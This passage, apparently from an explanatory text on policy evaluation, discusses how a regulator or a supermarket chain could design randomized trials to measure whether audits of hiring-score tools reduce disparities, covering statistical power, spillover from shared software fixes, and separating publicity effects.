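Adding employers is more efficient than sending more applications to the same ones. Even so, if the average gap is 5 points, audits of 200 employers would have to close more than half of it for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Using measurements taken before the audits would make the trial somewhat more sensitive.

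Shared software can also make the trial understate the effect. If an auditor finds a fault at one employer and the developer repairs the tool for every customer, employers in the second group benefit too. The regulator could put all of a developer's customers in the same group, but it would then have fewer independent units to compare. It should also decide in advance which faults are serious enough to report to everyone immediately, even if reporting them spoils part of the comparison.

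The regulator could separate the effect of the audit from that of publicity by publishing the findings for a random half of the audited employers immediately and for the rest after the follow-up. If only the first half improved, the publicity would have mattered more than the private report. The study would need more employers because it would be comparing smaller groups.

The supermarket could run a simpler version by itself. It could audit how recruiters use the scores in ten of its 120 stores each month, in random order, and compare the audited stores with those still waiting. Within a year, this would show whether auditing recruiters changed who got an interview. It would not test an audit of the model, because all the stores use the same model.
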